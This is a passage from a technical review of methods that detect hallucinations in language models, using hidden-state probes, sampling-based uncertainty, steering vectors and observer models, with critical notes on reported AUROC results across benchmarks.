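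EigenScore can miss a mistake that the model repeats every time. A model that learned one of TruthfulQA's misconceptions in training may give it in all ten answers. When Park and colleagues ran EigenScore on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.691 on TriviaQA but 0.453 on TruthfulQA, which is no better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce repeated mistakes by clipping extreme values in the second-to-last layer while the model writes. They limit each number in the hidden state to a range that excludes the highest and lowest 0.2% of its values across 3,000 stored tokens. The weights stay fixed, but this version of the method can change what the model writes.

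Generating ten answers to every question is also expensive. Semantic entropy probes, from Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, confine the extra sampling to training. For each training question, the model writes one main answer and ten more at a setting that encourages variety. A second model groups the ten by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

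$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If all ten answers are "Paris", the entropy is 0. If seven are "Paris", two are "Lyon" and one is "Rome", the entropy is 0.80.

Kossen and colleagues then divide the training questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. They train a logistic regression to predict the group from one hidden state. Checking a new answer then requires only its hidden state. Producing the training labels takes computing time, but nobody has to mark answers right or wrong.

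Kossen and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should be easier to find in its hidden states than the truth of its answers, because truth depends on the outside world. Their results fit this argument, at least on question sets the probes weren't trained on, where semantic entropy probes beat probes trained on correctness. The semantic entropy probes did worse than methods that sample several answers for every new question.

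A probe trained this way also has the same problem with repeated mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the training label is "low". More training data won't fix that, because the probe is trained to predict uncertainty rather than error.

### Answers that nobody has marked

A model in use produces a steady supply of unmarked answers, some right and some wrong. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use them to train a classifier. They collect the hidden states of these answers, subtract the overall average, and find the directions in which the states vary most (the top singular vectors). Each answer gets the score

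$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the answer's hidden state after subtracting the average, $v_j$ is one of the $k$ directions, and $\sigma_j$ is larger for directions with more variation. An answer far from the average gets a high score. Answers above a threshold become the "hallucinated" training set and the rest become the "truthful" one. A small neural network then learns to separate the two sets.

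This works only if hallucinated answers lie further from the average than correct ones. Du and colleagues expect this because most answers should be correct. To see why that matters, suppose correct answers all sit at one point on a line and hallucinated ones at another point 1 unit away. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, the squared distances from the average are 0.01 for correct answers and 0.81 for hallucinated ones. At 50%, both are 0.25, so the score can't separate them. At 70%, the correct answers are further away, so the training labels are reversed. Real hidden states vary in more ways than this, and the directions with the most variation could also reflect the topic or length of an answer.

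Du and colleagues say that their method needs no human annotation, but they use 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. For TruthfulQA, by comparison, they use about 510 unlabelled answers. A hundred labels is still a small number, and a developer would want some anyway to test whether the detector works.

On Llama-2-7B-chat's own answers to TruthfulQA, HaloScope's AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a version trained with labels. Its AUROC was 0.774 on TriviaQA, 0.764 on CoQA and 0.940 on TyDi QA, a reading-comprehension dataset. An answer counted as correct if its BLEURT score, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer, was high enough.

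The choice of grader matters a lot. Park and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 for HaloScope with Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA when BLEURT graded the answers, and 0.634 when GPT-4o did.

### Training answers written to order

Another way to avoid marking answers is to have a model write some true answers and some false ones. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, does this with a method called PALE, which gives Claude prompts modelled on those behind HaluEval. PALE labels each answer according to its prompt, so an answer written in response to the "hallucination" prompt counts as hallucinated. An automatic filter then selects the best examples.

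A frozen open model reads all these answers, and PALE fits one bell-shaped distribution to the hidden states of the true answers and one to those of the false answers. To check a new answer, it compares the distances to the two distributions:

$$\delta = \text{MD}(z;\,\text{hallucinated}) - \text{MD}(z;\,\text{truthful})$$

Here $z$ is the answer's hidden state and MD is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to gaps in directions where the distribution is wide. By this formula, a high $\delta$ should mean the answer is truthful, since its hidden state is far from those of the hallucinated examples. Li and colleagues describe a high value as a sign of hallucination, so either the formula or the description must have its sign reversed.

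The test answers came from the models themselves. With Qwen2.5-7B, PALE's AUROC was 0.837 on TruthfulQA, 0.783 on TriviaQA, 0.790 on CoQA and 0.728 on TyDi QA. These results are encouraging for a detector trained on deliberately false answers from another model.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because it is unclear which Llama model was tested. Li and colleagues call it "LLaMA-3.1-7B", but Llama 3.1 doesn't come in that size, and they cite the Llama 2 paper. Most of their scores for competing methods are also nearly identical to those that Du and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-chat. If that is the model, HaloScope's original scores are higher than PALE's on three of the four datasets, including TruthfulQA (0.786 against 0.732). Li and colleagues conclude that PALE is better, but they list a much lower HaloScope score of 0.702 for TruthfulQA. On CoQA, PALE scored only 0.579,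 while comparing the wording of several sampled answers scored 0.744.

### A trained vector added to the hidden states

The methods described so far use the hidden states unchanged. Park and colleagues instead train a single vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), that makes correct and hallucinated answers easier to separate.

Once the model has finished an answer, the software runs the question and answer through it again. At one layer $l$, it adds the vector $v$ to the hidden state of every token:

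$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \lambda v$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 5. The later layers process these altered states as usual, and the detector takes the last token's hidden state from the final layer, rescaled to length 1. It compares this state, $r$, with two reference vectors of length 1, one for truthful answers ($\mu_T$) and one for hallucinated answers ($\mu_H$):

$$p(\text{truthful}) = \sigma\big(10\,(\mu_T \cdot r - \mu_H \cdot r)\big)$$

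If $r$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the truthful vector and 0.4 with the hallucinated one, the probability is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. This last step is a linear probe. The unusual part is the vector $v$, which changes the hidden states the probe reads.

Park and colleagues train the vector in two stages. They first fit it to 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for each of the other datasets. The detector then assigns provisional labels to unlabelled answers, keeping the overall share of hallucinations the same as in the labelled set. In the second stage, they add the 128 answers with the most confident provisional labels and train again. About 95% of these labels were right on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA.

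Like HaloScope, TSV uses 100 labelled pairs for tuning, including choosing the layer for each dataset. This brings its total to 132 labels for TruthfulQA and 164 for the other datasets.

Park and colleagues ran several of the methods on the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with BLEURT as the grader:

| Method | Correctness labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
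| Perplexity | None | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| EigenScore | None | 0.453 | 0.691 | 0.596 | 0.567 |
| CCS | None for training | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| HaloScope | 100 for tuning | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | Whole training set | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| TSV | 32 or 64, plus 100 for tuning | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| TSV, fully labelled | Whole training set | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

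(SciQ consists of science questions, and NQ Open of questions that people typed into Google.)

TSV comes within 0.032 of its fully labelled version on every dataset. HaloScope does no better than perplexity on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, although perplexity uses neither labels nor hidden states. HaloScope does much better than perplexity on the other two datasets.

Most of TSV's performance comes from the labelled answers. Trained on only the 32 labelled answers, it scored 0.809 on TruthfulQA, and adding the unlabelled answers raised this to 0.842. When Park and colleagues left out the vector and trained only the two reference vectors, the score was 0.522.

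TSV beat SAPLMA on all four datasets even though SAPLMA used every label, but this is less impressive than it looks because Lee and colleagues had already found SAPLMA weaker than a well-regularised logistic regression on supplied answers. Park and colleagues don't include the more natural comparison, which is that logistic regression trained on the same 132 or 164 labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, SAPLMA beat TSV on TriviaQA, 0.820 to 0.798.

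Small score differences on TruthfulQA mean little because the test set has only about 204 answers, which gives a sampling error of around 0.03. The choice of grader can also change the score. When GPT-4o graded the answers, TSV scored 0.751 on Llama-3.1-8B instead of 0.842, though its score on Qwen2.5-7B barely changed.

### Is a model with an added vector still frozen?

TSV leaves all the weights unchanged, so the model counts as frozen under this report's definition. TSV adds its vector only after the answer is complete, so it can't affect the answer, and removing the vector restores the model exactly. Clipping in *INSIDE* interferes more because it happens while the model is still generating the answer.

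However, adding the same vector to every token at one layer is mathematically the same as giving that layer an extra set of trained constants, so one could fairly describe TSV as a very lightly fine-tuned copy of the model that only checks answers. Park and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, using the same training procedure and data. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA trained 3.4 million parameters and scored 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA. TSV trained 4,096 parameters and scored 0.842 and 0.840.

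The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants the model's answers to stay the same, but TSV does need more computation than an ordinary probe. A probe can use the hidden states that the model computed while writing, whereas TSV has to recompute every layer above the one where it adds the vector. Training also takes more computation, because each update to the vector requires backpropagation through those layers.

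The distinction matters more for anyone studying what the model represents. A high TSV score shows that a small change can make correct and hallucinated answers separable, but they may have been less separable in the original hidden states.

### A direction from fifty questions

A much simpler way to use few labels is to compute a mean-difference direction from them. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) did this with fifty multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. For each question, it subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the right one. The average of the fifty differences points from wrong answers to right ones, and a new answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that average.

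Armstrong and colleagues found the simple direction using 200 labelled answers, from 50 questions with four options each, and used further labelled questions to choose the layer. Doubling the number of questions to 100 didn't improve accuracy. A logistic regression trained on the same 200 hidden states was within 2.1 percentage points of the simple direction.

Subtracting the wrong answers is important. When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the hidden state of the question with no answer, the direction mostly reflected whether an answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B, this version picked the right option 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the version that subtracted wrong answers was right 66.5% of the time.

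The direction detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.693 on 1,999 supplied answers using Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the model's length-adjusted log-probability of each answer. Directions from different benchmarks appeared to be nearly perpendicular, with most cosines below 0.17. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models contain more information about correctness than appears in their outputs, and represent different kinds of correctness separately.

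The claim that hidden states contain more information than the outputs depends heavily on which baseline the detector is compared with. Armstrong and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer separately, which also depends on how common the wording is. A detector could beat that baseline even if a better prompt would draw the same information out of the model's outputs.

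Some of the results also suggest that the directions for factual questions are not separate. On the biology questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the direction from ARC-Challenge improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 20.4 points over the baseline, while the direction from the biology questions added nothing. This is easier to explain if the two benchmarks share a direction than if they involve different kinds of correctness. The biology questions may have given a poor estimate of the shared direction, since that estimate came from at most 30 examples. Noise in such estimates also makes directions look closer to perpendicular than they are.

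The ARC-Challenge direction didn't help with freely written answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have reached 46.7%.

Two papers that use other baselines find smaller gains from hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from prompt features such as the question's category, a difference within the noise of the test.

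*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. It rose by only 0.002 and 0.004 on questions about whether certain identifiers exist in a database, where the output-based detector was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically significant, so the hidden states did add information. A developer who can see a model's output probabilities should probably build a detector from those first, then check whether a probe improves it enough to justify collecting the labels.

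## Can an error be caught before or during the answer?

Most of the detectors described so far are applied to a finished answer. But the model computes hidden states for the question first, and then for each token as it generates the answer, so a probe can start earlier. An earlier warning leaves more options for dealing with a possible error, but the probe has less information to use.

| When the probe reads | What the hidden states can reflect | What a warning makes possible |
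|---|---|---|
| After the question | The question | Declining, fetching documents or switching models before any text appears |
| At each token | The question and the answer so far | Stopping partway, or highlighting the suspect words |
| At each claim | Everything up to the end of that claim | Removing or checking one claim |
| After the answer | The question and the whole answer | Withholding or replacing the answer |

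### A risk rather than an error

Language models usually pick each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Before the answer exists, a detector can at best estimate how often the model gets that question wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, write this risk as

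$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is wrong}]$$

where $x$ is the question and the sum covers every answer $a$ the model might give.

This limits how accurate any early warning can be. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 80% of the time on the hard half, and a detector knows these rates exactly. If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, there is a 64% chance that the wrong one comes from the hard group and the right one from the easy group, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 32% of cases, both come from the same group, and the detector can only guess, which is right half the time. Its AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and no early probe could do better.

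The ceiling disappears if the model always picks its most probable token, because the question then determines the answer. Even so, a small probe would have to predict the outcome of all the model's remaining computation.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev train their probe to predict the risk of a wrong answer. The model answers each training question ten times, and the share of wrong answers becomes the target. A question with three wrong answers gets 0.3, whereas the usual method would label it 0 or 1 based on a single answer. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the risk, with a standard error of about 0.14 when the true risk is 0.3. On three datasets, these targets raised the average AUROC of warnings given before the answer by 0.02 to 0.03. The method requires a person or program to grade ten answers per training question.

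### Reading the question

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HALT*, built a detector that runs while the model is already answering. They later renamed the method DRIFT, a name that an unrelated detector also uses. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question, and the software copies the question tokens' hidden states from a middle layer (usually layer 19 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B).
2. While the model starts writing, a small separate network with 4 to 30 million parameters reads those states and estimates the chance that the answer will be correct.
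3. If the risk is low, the user gets the answer as usual. If it is high, the software sends the question to a stronger model or fetches documents.

To get training labels, Bhatnagar and colleagues had each model answer every question once and asked GPT-4o to compare the answer with a reference. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, this produced about 31,000 labeled answers.

They put the extra computation at less than a thousandth of what the model needs to generate one token. That seems right only for their smallest detectors. A 4-million-parameter network reading a 20-token question uses roughly 1% of the computation that a 7-billion-parameter model uses per token, which is still negligible. They haven't measured how much the routing in step 3 improves the answers users get.

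The table shows AUROC on the models' own answers, averaged over Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice professional and academic questions, and WebQuestions has short factual questions.

| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| Probe on the question and answer | 0.906 | 0.859 | 0.802 | 0.843 |
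| Semantic entropy | 0.786 | 0.778 | 0.696 | 0.792 |
| HaloScope | 0.798 | 0.723 | 0.795 | 0.766 |

The question-only probe beat both semantic entropy and HaloScope in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though semantic entropy uses several complete answers to each question. But the probe learned from thousands of labeled answers and semantic entropy uses no labels, so the comparison doesn't show that reading the question is inherently better than sampling.

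Letting the probe also read the answer raised AUROC by 0.042 on average. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this improvement marginal, but in some cases it was larger than that suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.940, so the probe ranked a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about 6% of the time, down from about 13%.

They also report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 85.7% to 97.7% if it declines to answer the 60% of questions with the lowest scores. But their own counts put its accuracy on TriviaQA at 56.7%, so the 85.7% figure is either a mistake or comes from a different set of questions.

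Part of the signal a question-only probe detects has little to do with the particular model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) built a probe from hidden states at the question's last token, using the direction from the mean for wrongly answered questions to the mean for correctly answered ones. Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. A classifier given only a general-purpose embedding of the question's text scored 0.76 to 0.85 and did better for five of the six models. Obscure questions are hard for most models, and a classifier can recognize them from their wording alone. Tests of early-warning probes should therefore include a text-only baseline.

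Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got reasonable results with about 160 labelled answers, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those replies tended to get the lowest scores. For models that gave such replies, some of the AUROC therefore comes from predicting when the model will admit ignorance rather than when it will hallucinate.

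### Prompt Embedding Probes

An ordinary probe has to make do with whatever the model happens to compute. Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP), the method of Mrykhin and Malykh, try to make the hidden states more informative. PEP inserts $M$ trainable vectors into the input, usually at the beginning:

$$(p_1, \dots, p_M, e_1, \dots, e_T)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_T$ represent the ordinary tokens. The frozen model processes the whole sequence, and a linear probe reads one hidden state from one layer. Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe's weights together. The vectors work somewhat like an instruction in the prompt, except that they needn't correspond to any words. With five inserted vectors, PEP trains 24,577 parameters for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe alone.

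Like the TSV detector of Park and colleagues, PEP has to run the text through the model again, and training it requires backpropagation through the model. Training PEP for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA took about 85 minutes on one GPU.

Mrykhin and Malykh trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, 6,473 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 8,000 from MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). With the probe reading the second-last token of the model's own answer, AUROC was:

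| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Linear | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | PEP | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | Linear | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-8B | PEP | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | Linear | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-32B | PEP | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.838 |

Mrykhin and Malykh then moved the probe to the point just before the answer begins. In eight of the nine combinations, PEP still beat the linear probe that reads the finished answer. These include at least two of the three models on GSM8K, so a probe can learn to predict failures on mathematics from the question. The directions from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, but they were trained on trivia and were being tested on whether they carried over to a new subject.

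A better-regularised linear probe might close some of the gap. Mrykhin and Malykh set the probe's penalty at $C = 1$, while Lee and colleagues got better results with a much stronger penalty, $C = 0.001$. The linear scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K also fall as the models get larger and their hidden states longer, which is consistent with overfitting.

### The same probe before and after the answer

PEP's result compares a stronger method before the answer with a weaker one after it, so it doesn't measure the effect of timing alone. Miftakhova and Zaytsev measured that effect by keeping the method the same, using five models of up to 9 billion parameters and the models' own answers.

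Their main method is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

$$\hat h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}$$

The vector $q$ is trained, and a logistic regression then reads the weighted average $\hat h$. The linear probe in the table averages all the tokens equally. These are mean AUROCs over the five models:

| Probe | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
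|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, before | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Linear, after | 0.716 | 0.686 | 0.682 |
| Attention with ten-answer targets, before | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| Attention with ten-answer targets, after | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.715 |

Waiting until the model has answered barely improves the attention probe's score on Natural Questions, but raises it by 0.043 on SQuAD and 0.065 on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest that on such questions more of the uncertainty arises while the model writes the answer. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe scored 0.588 before the answer and 0.727 after it.

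Some of the HotpotQA scores may have been copied by mistake. In five of ten comparisons, the attention probe has the same score with ordinary labels as with ten-answer targets, down to the last digit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The linear probe loses more, between 0.07 and 0.11, when it reads early. It also uses the last layer, which is usually a poor choice, so part of the attention probe's advantage may come from the layer rather than attention.

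*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* also compares the two positions, using linear probes trained on English or Hindi and tested on a mixture of both. In all six comparisons, probes scored 0.01 to 0.06 higher on the last token of the answer than on the last token of the prompt. One of the three models, Mistral-7B, answered under 1% of the mixed-language questions correctly, so its scores depend on at most about 20 correct answers.

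### What a warning before the answer misses

Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector can identify when a model lacks knowledge, but cannot detect logical errors in its reasoning or false beliefs learned from its training data.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of notable people and looked at the wrong answers whose questions had scored highest. In one of these confident mistakes, the model gave 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Because Milne is famous, a probe that reads only the question would reasonably predict a correct answer. Only a probe that reads the answer could detect the wrong digit. The same is true when a model makes an addition error in the fourth step of a calculation or miscopies a name from a document in its prompt.

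Waiting until the model has answered may not help much with learned misconceptions. If a model has learned a popular myth, its hidden states may look much the same after it repeats the myth as after it states a fact.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested how quickly detection improves as the model writes its answer. They used MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-7B reasons through several steps before choosing an option. They trained a detector on complete answers and then gave it only the first part of each one. AUROC rose steadily, by 0.049, as the share of the answer it received grew from 5% to 100%. If AUROC ended at the 0.871 they report for complete answers, it started at about 0.82, slightly below the 0.832 of the detector that uses only the question. Because the detector was trained only on complete answers, one trained on partial answers might do better early on.

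### One token at a time

A probe can also score each token as the model writes, showing which words are suspect. This needs no extra run of the language model because generating the text already produces the hidden states. MATS, a research training programme, lists work by Obeso and colleagues that uses this method to flag invented names, dates and citations as the text streams.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower when they have to locate each wrong token than when they judge a whole response. Most tokens in a long answer aren't errors, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections. A probe also can't judge a token before the model has picked it. In "Milne was born in 1892", there is no error until the model writes the year.

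In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang argue that a linear probe is too simple for detecting hallucinations. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on LongFact, a collection of long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet had searched the web for each name, date, place and citation in the answers and marked whether it found support.

The training loss has four parts. The most important, focal loss, gives extra weight to tokens the probe gets wrong, so that the many easy tokens don't dominate. Another part scores whole phrases, so that the tokens of a single invented name count together. A third penalises the probe for giving high scores everywhere, and the last penalises changes to the language model's predictions.

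The table shows their results. "Recall" here is the share of hallucinated tokens the probe detects when it wrongly flags 10% of the other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B generated the LongFact answers, and Llama-3.1-8B generated the rest.

| Dataset | Reported AUROC, linear | Reported AUROC, network | Recall, linear | Recall, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
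| HealthBench (medical) | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The network looks better almost everywhere, but these numbers have problems. For every probe, the AUROC and accuracy match to four decimal places. They measure different things, so one column is probably mislabelled. It seems to be the AUROC column, because the linear probe's recall on TriviaQA is only 0.173, and a detector with that recall at that false-alarm rate would normally have an AUROC of at most about 0.72. Accuracy means little when hallucinated tokens are rare. On the augmented LongFact data, the network's listed accuracy is 0.940, but it caught just 8% of hallucinated tokens at the threshold used.

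Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a more reliable measure. The network's advantage in recall is 0.013 to 0.035 on three datasets and much larger on TriviaQA. But the network's TriviaQA figure, 0.6891, matches the linear probe's LongFact figure to four digits, so it could be a copying error.

It is also doubtful that the language model was frozen throughout. Liang and Wang say that it was, but they report that removing the penalty for changing the model's predictions lowered the AUROC by 0.023. If the weights never changed, the predictions wouldn't change either, so the penalty would always be zero and removing it would have no effect. They also mention LoRA adapters, which change a model's behaviour. Some of the scores may therefore come from a lightly fine-tuned model.

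Non-linear probes may well help on single tokens, even though they have barely helped on whole answers, but this is weak evidence. The choice of loss seems to matter more than the type of probe. Removing focal loss lowered performance by 0.372, several times the largest difference between the network and the linear probe.

Which tokens the probe reads also matters. Miftakhova and Zaytsev cite a finding by Orgad and colleagues that the signal is concentrated at specific tokens.

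### One claim at a time

A single score for a whole answer becomes less useful as answers get longer. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 64%. A detector could correctly flag most such biographies without showing the reader which claims to check. Token scores can be too fine-grained, because a false statement can consist entirely of words that are fine individually. "Milne wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh* for his daughter" names a real author and a real book, but Milne's only child was a son.

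Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, split a long answer into separate factual claims, take a hidden state for each claim, and use a linear probe to estimate whether the claim is true. They would split the sentence "Milne was born in London in 1882 and studied mathematics at Cambridge" into claims about the birthplace, the year, the subject and the university, and score each one separately. They tested this on answers from open models with up to 405 billion parameters.

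When software splits an answer into claims, it has to fill in who and where in a phrase like "he studied there." The rewritten claim may not match any exact wording in the original answer, so someone has to decide which hidden state should represent it. The probe can score a claim only once it is complete, so the warning comes later than a token-level one. It can still come before the end of a long answer if the software splits the text as the model writes.

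Sampling methods can also check individual claims by having the model write the biography several more times and seeing whether each claim reappears, but the check can't finish until the model has written the extra versions. Han and colleagues found that their probes were about as accurate as these methods while using only one answer.

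## Does the detector need access to the model that wrote the answer?

An ordinary probe uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-4, and it stops working when a developer replaces an open model with a newer one. A detector that uses a different model's hidden states avoids both problems. This works well for answers based on supplied documents, where the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer seem to add little.

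### What happens when the model changes

A given position in the hidden state, such as the 500th number, has no shared meaning across models. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to detect hallucinations from one model's hidden states, then applied it to those of another model answering the same questions. Across five pairs of models, its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. Features describing how different tokens' hidden states relate to each other transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.67, but perplexity scored about 0.63 without any training.

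It is possible to translate a probe from one model to another. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, run the same 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and find the rotation $R$ that brings one set of hidden states closest to the other. If $w$ is the old probe's weights, the new model's probe is

$$w_{\text{new}} = R\,w$$

On TruthfulQA, translated mean-difference probes reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the same kind of probe trained directly on the new model. A developer could match the translated probe by training a new one on about 21 labelled examples. Alpman and Altun say retraining is usually better if the original labelled texts are still available.

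Translation worked less well when the labels depended on the new model's behaviour. For a probe that predicted whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion, translation lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.62 with logistic regression and from 0.78 to 0.71 with the mean difference. Hallucination labels also depend on the model's behaviour, since two models get different questions wrong, so a probe for a model's own errors may translate worse than the TruthfulQA result suggests.

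### Reading the answer with an observer

The alternative is to probe an observer, a separate model that only reads the finished answer. This differs little from ordinary probing. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) points out that running a finished prompt and response through the generator again reproduces the hidden states it had while writing. With an observer, the finished text is run through a different model instead.

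The probe now depends on the observer, which the developer can keep when the generator changes. The observer can't provide any trace of how the generator arrived at the answer, such as a near tie between two names. That matters less for faithfulness, because whether the answer is supported depends only on the documents and the answer. If there are no documents and the answer is a birthday, the observer's hidden states can help only if they carry some information about that birthday.

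### The Grounding Probe

Rathmayr and colleagues call their observer-based detector the Grounding Probe. It works in three steps:

1. The observer reads the documents, the question and the response as one text, without generating anything.
2. The software takes the hidden states from one layer near the middle and averages them over the response. It leaves out the documents' tokens because every response to the same documents shares them.
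3. It standardises the average, keeps only the 512 directions in which the training examples varied most, and applies logistic regression.

Besides the probe on Qwen2.5 14B described earlier, they trained probes on three smaller observers with the same 15,090 RAGTruth responses. A response counted as hallucinated if annotators had marked any part of it. These are the results on the 2,700 test responses, with F1 at a cut-off of 0.5:

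| Observer | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |

A bigger observer helps only slightly.

The averaging in step 2 matters much more. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, averaged hidden states scored 0.733 to 0.803 across the four observers, while the second-last token scored 0.632 to 0.703. Sadeghi and Becker found a small difference in the other direction on TruthfulQA. The results probably differ because TruthfulQA answers are short, whereas a RAGTruth response can contain one unsupported phrase among several accurate sentences, and the last few tokens may contain little information about it. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

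Limiting the probe's capacity, as in step 3, also mattered. With all 5,120 dimensions and the default penalty of $C = 1$, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B almost memorised the training set, with an AUROC of 0.9995, but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Keeping 512 directions raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Reducing the dimensions isn't essential, though, since probes with all of them and a tuned penalty did slightly better, at 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers. That fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a strong penalty helps. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the 512 directions because they require no tuning.

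More training data didn't make up for using the wrong kind of data. Probes trained on 100,000 to 428,619 question-answering examples, without documents and with labels based on overlap with a reference answer, scored 0.642 to 0.723 on the same RAGTruth test. Those probes also used other layers, compressed observers and no limit on dimensions, so the labels account for only part of the difference. They scored 0.08 to 0.21 below a RAGTruth probe that also had no limit on dimensions.

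Asking the observers directly worked worse than probing them. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each one whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.728 for Qwen2.5 14B, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. However, they used a single untuned prompt, and an AUROC below 0.5 suggests that it suited Llama poorly. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, wording strongly affected the same model's verdicts, so a better prompt would probably narrow the gap.

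### Combining it with a fine-tuned detector

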